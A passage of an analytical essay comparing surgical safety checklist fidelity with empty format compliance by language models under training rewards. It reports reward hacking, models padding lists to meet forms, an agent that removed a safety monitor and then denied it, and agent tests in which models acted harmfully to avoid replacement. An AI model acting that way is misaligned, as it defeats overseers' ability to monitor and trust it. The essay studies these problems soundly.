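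*Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of operations on 4,581 patients to compare outcomes between operations with high and low fidelity. Møller and colleagues cite it as showing that patients did better when teams performed the checklist well. But teams are more likely to skip the checklist when patients are already in danger, so patients whose teams used it fully would tend to do better even if it had no effect. In the Swiss records, emergencies made up 45% of the operations in which staff applied no stage of the checklist, but only 18% of those in which they applied all three. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduces this problem, but only as far as the danger was recorded. A trial that randomly assigned some teams to training in performing the checklist well, and then compared complications,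 would be more convincing.

### What raised fidelity

Adherence is usually lowest at the sign-out. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observed adherence of 96% to 100% at the time-out in a Basel hospital, but only 22% at the sign-out. This may be due less to attitudes than to timing, because staff are busy with different tasks at the end of an operation.

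Tully, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*, tested this idea in Oxford. They first measured each team member's workload at the end of seven operations, for four minutes around each of three events. Of the 28 minutes measured around each event, the whole team was free for three when the nurses finished counting, ten when the surgeon finished closing the wound, and two when staff moved the patient. The researchers therefore moved the sign-out to just after the wound was closed. A nurse now started it by addressing the surgeon, who had to repeat the information back. For the second part, staff discussed and wrote down the plan for the patient's care in the recovery room.

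The vascular surgery department adopted the new sign-out, and an orthopedic department kept the old one for comparison. The table shows the share of observed operations that met each standard.

| Sign-out | Vascular, before (34) | Vascular, after (34) | Orthopedic, before (76) | Orthopedic, after (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 68% | 85% | 63% | 73% |
| Whole team present | 82% | 100% | 72% | 80% |
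| Active participation | 62% | 91% | 70% | 46% |

Participation improved greatly with the new sign-out, although the study wasn't randomized and the staff knew they were being observed. In the orthopedic department, where the procedure didn't change, full completion appeared to rise while active participation fell by about a third. A manager who looked only at completed checklists would have thought the department was improving.

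The rise in orthopedic completion is less certain than Tully and colleagues suggest, and less certain than the fall in participation. They report a statistically significant rise (P = 0.041), but that value comes from comparing completed, partial and missed sign-outs together. Missed sign-outs also increased, from 3 of 76 to 5 of 41. When full completion is tested alone, the change is not significant.

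Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form at their Australian hospital with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign, coached individual staff, and kept adjusting the program in response to complaints and suggestions. Compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. They measured it by watching operations, so better paperwork can't explain the rise. Because they made the changes together, their results don't show which ones mattered. Cushley, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Writing's on the wall*, report even higher compliance with a new checklist in a British hospital trust. Compliance with the sign-in was 91% after the checklist was introduced and 99% at a later audit, with the whole team taking part every time. Neither project had a comparison group.

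Recordings can also give staff feedback while they work. Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Overdyk and colleagues in which real-time feedback from video multiplied the odds of compliance by 3.37 at the time-out, 2.75 at the sign-in and 2.4 at the sign-out. If a team had previously complied half the time at each stage, these increases would raise its compliance to about 77%, 73% and 71%.

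Moving the checklist from paper to a screen seems to affect teamwork less than some surgeons feared. In the Belgian operations, teams covered fewer items with the electronic version than with paper, but Turley and Brindle note that communication, attitude and engagement did not differ significantly. They attach more importance to surgeons, who influence how seriously everyone else takes the checklist.

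*Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) analyzed recordings of 7,243 operations at seven North American medical centers. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of them, but on average only about three quarters of the staff paused and took part. When team members introduced themselves, they went on to cover 31.3% of the time-out prompts, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. The introductions may have encouraged people to speak, or more careful teams may have been more likely to introduce themselves.

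## How far the comparison between models and organizations holds

An empty pair of think tags resembles a false tick on a surgical checklist, because each satisfies a rule without serving the rule's purpose. Findings about one apply to the other only if the same factors worsen or reduce both problems. Researchers have at least partly tested four claims about such factors on models, but only one claim has good tests in both models and organizations.

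Two of the claims rest partly on an experiment by Barali and Paudel (2026). In *Padding to k*, they gave eight open models 558 real documents and asked them to list every item of one kind, such as the requests in an email. In some trials, the required form called for more entries than the document had items. One email contained a single request, but the form required at least three entries. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters listed the request, a sentence that was not a request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

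| Claim | Tested in | Models | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger pressure on the visible requirement widens the gap | Models only | Barali and Paudel raised the required minimum and found more padding | A third of English ambulance trusts altered response times under star ratings, but this doesn't isolate the effect of pressure |
| An independent observer reveals the gap | Both | Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges rejected many criteria that the training judge had credited | Møller and colleagues' videos confirmed 47% of checklist items, while nurses had ticked 89% |
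| A better observer narrows the gap but can't repair a list that omits what matters | Models; only the first half in organizations | Mahmoud and colleagues found fewer false credits with a stronger judge, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained medical model | Overdyk and colleagues raised compliance with video feedback; for omissions there are only cases, such as the eye hospital that Bevan and Hood describe |
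| A permitted "not done" or "not known" makes records more honest | Models only | Usman found that it stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers but helped few open models | No test found |

### What the tests show about pressure, observers and escape options

When the form stated a minimum but software didn't enforce it, the share of lists longer than the true count rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. Raising the minimum from three to five added another 0.61 entries on average. This pressure came from an instruction rather than a reward. In the closest test during training, by Bottman and Oblomkov, a coding model stopped reporting bugs when the reward for a verified verdict was slightly too low. None of the teams that added a format reward to an accuracy reward reported a similar test of the format reward's weight.

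The hospital evidence partly contradicts the claim about pressure. In Aveling and colleagues' study, false ticks were common at Mbile, the African hospital where nobody monitored the checklist, while teams in the audited British hospitals did the checks aloud. Senior colleagues in Britain also supported the checklist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auditing. Still, Mbile shows that a large gap between recorded and actual checks can exist without pressure from auditors.

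Independent observers find gaps between form and substance in both models and organizations, but the size of the gap depends on what they count. On one set of outputs, the measured gain from training was 14.2 points with a permissive extractor and 3.8 with Lyu's. In an earlier pilot, the permissive extractor had recorded an answer for 10.0% of the base model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's, even though those outputs stated none. Møller and colleagues could have made the opposite error, because they counted a check as missing if staff did it silently.

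Without an observer, researchers can't tell whether a checklist failed or staff never really used it. PPAHS's *6 Must Do's to Ensure Safety Checklists Work* (2016) quotes this objection from Berry, Haynes and Lagoo, three physicians commenting on a study by Bock. The study seemed to measure checklist use mainly by whether someone had completed the form, and counted 80% completion as full implementation. AORN's *Safety*, advice from an association of operating room nurses, recommends that hospitals watch operations, possibly with undercover observers, because audits of records overstate completion.

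Checking only the form can make the problem worse. Some software rejects a list that is too short and sends the model the error message. When Barali and Paudel used this method, padding became far more common in every run, rising from 10.0% to 69.0% for the Qwen model that had listed the sign-off. Checking that each entry appears in the document would catch only about half of the added entries, since most were real text from the document but of the wrong kind. English hospitals similarly put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

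The results for escape options are mixed. When software enforced the minimum, allowing "N/A" entries reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. Without enforcement, a line saying that fewer items were fine removed the minimum's average effect, but the models then missed more true items. Usman suggests that escape options fail because developers train models to treat a valid form as compulsory and abstention as optional. Nobody has tested that explanation by training a model both ways.

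I found no hospital study that compared a checklist with a "not done" box to the same checklist without one. Nurses at Mbile could leave the form blank but ticked the items anyway, perhaps because a completed form seemed safer, which is a reason to doubt that the box alone would be enough. It probably helps only if people feel safe using it. Similarly, the reward for abstaining in training has to be large enough to compete with the expected reward for guessing.

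### Staff have reasons, while training selects outputs

People who fill in a form falsely usually have reasons, such as fear for their jobs or too little time at the end of an operation, and those reasons suggest remedies. Staff can also object to a rule, and Brown and colleagues adapted their checklist program in response to such complaints.

A model in training can't object to its reward, and it can end up complying emptily without intending to deceive. Training reinforced short outputs in the model that answered a request for an explanation with the single word "config", because those outputs broke fewer rules. Protecting staff from blame therefore has no direct counterpart in a training run. Fixing an answer extractor doesn't help a nurse who has no time to hold a sign-out.

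Released models may still give false accounts of what they did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial resembles an employee's false report more than an empty think section does. But we can't tell from the incident alone whether any particular reward caused it.

Developers can find causes much more easily than organizations can, because they can train two copies of the same model and change one thing. Bottman and Oblomkov did this when they replaced their checker with a lottery. A hospital can't repeat last year without the checklist. The Norwegian trial came closest to such a comparison, because its surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order.

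Researchers have used this advantage less than they could. Many of the training comparisons used a single run, and most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Hospital studies are messier, but they take place in the setting people care about.

Hospital studies also measure harm to patients, such as deaths and complications, while most model studies measure a score. This matters because a wide gap between records and practice doesn't always mean great harm. In the Dutch study that Biffl and colleagues cite, mortality fell even though most teams left the checklist incomplete. Model studies can show that a format penalty made a search agent answer fewer questions correctly, or that a rubric led to more false medical claims, but they rarely show what happened to anyone who relied on the answers.

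### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied incomplete contracts, which don't specify the reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write a complete one in practice. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. People can't foresee every case, writing more terms takes effort, and some terms can't be enforced because nobody can verify whether they were met.

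Format rewards fit the problem of verification best, because a program can check for think tags much more easily than it can check the reasoning between them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a similar example from earlier economists, in which a repair shop pays mechanics for completed repairs and so gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The shop can count repairs much more easily than it can judge a diagnosis.

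Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that courts and social norms in effect add unwritten terms to human contracts. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase appears in its path. If the reward doesn't account for the vase, the robot will knock it over. A human worker with the same contract would walk around it, because breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or guilt. The two conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will require systems that can learn and apply such norms.

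Norms do not necessarily help staff handle an incomplete checklist better than a model handles an incomplete reward. In the surgical evidence from Mbile, local practice was to fill the gap with false ticks, so norms can also support empty compliance. Language models, meanwhile, have learned more about norms than the robot in the example, since they are trained on a great deal of human writing. Yoon and colleagues' CALIF method uses this by rewarding a constrained answer to which the original model would also assign a high probability given the request without the constraint. This works somewhat like an unwritten term that the response should still answer the question.

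Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise several objections to their own comparison:

- Workers have interests of their own, while a designer chooses an AI system's goal, so there should be no conflict to manage. They reply that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want.
- Designers don't bargain with machines over rewards, so explanations of incomplete contracts that depend on bargaining don't carry over easily.
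- Outside penalties, such as damages or the loss of future work, seem hard to apply to AI. They suggest building in a cost for actions that a community would judge wrong.

The mathematics of contracts also assumes an agent who picks the best response, and GRPO doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. The theory is a good source of hypotheses about format rewards, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* tests none of them by experiment.

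### Teaching the purpose of a rule

If no list of rules can be complete, a developer or a hospital might explain what the rules are for. OpenAI went further in this direction on October 29, 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as the reason that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and is exploring new training methods to teach the values, with results still to come.

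The change to the Spec may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and still based on rules of action. The Spec also warns against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the revision shows what OpenAI intends, not whether teaching purposes works. OpenAI also retired style guidance, but that doesn't show whether it uses format rewards in training.

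*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers experimental evidence, from another kind of training, that identical examples can teach different lessons. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One set appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. Both copies then trained on identical examples of the preferences. The first went on to favor cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Rewarding a well-formed output could likewise teach a model to show its reasoning or merely to print the tags.

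Li and colleagues also compared three sets of guidance built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added reasons, and one added detailed subrules about as long as the reasons. They tested the models as email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Both additions improved behavior, but reasons did more to reduce how often the models misused a safety policy to justify harm. In a Qwen2.5 model, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Because the reasons and subrules were about equal in length, extra text alone doesn't explain why reasons worked better on this measure.

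*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave reduced misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also displayed good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But the researchers warn that a model might memorize a document about its values without adopting them, which would also be surface conformity, but to stated values rather than to examples of behavior.

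These experiments concern serious misconduct by agents, and neither tests a format reward. I found no experiment that trained the same model with the same format reward, with and without an explanation of what the format was for. The explanation might change which outputs the model produces at first. But if the reward gave the same score whether or not the tags contained reasoning, nothing in it would keep the model from dropping the reasoning later. Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show the improvements would last under a reward that favored the behavior that had been trained away.

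The evidence from hospitals is weaker still. *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011) draws on interviews with surgeons and the people who introduced the checklist at five hospitals in Washington State. It concludes that success depended on whether leaders could explain persuasively why to use the checklist and show staff how, adapting as they went. A 2024 report from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls these interviews preliminary. The interviews can't show whether success came from the explanation, the demonstration, or good management in general.

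Explaining the purpose may also fail when a lack of understanding isn't the obstacle. A nurse who knows why the team should introduce themselves may still be unable to make a senior surgeon stop and do it. I found no hospital trial that randomly assigned some teams to hear the reasons for the checklist while giving all teams the same practical training.
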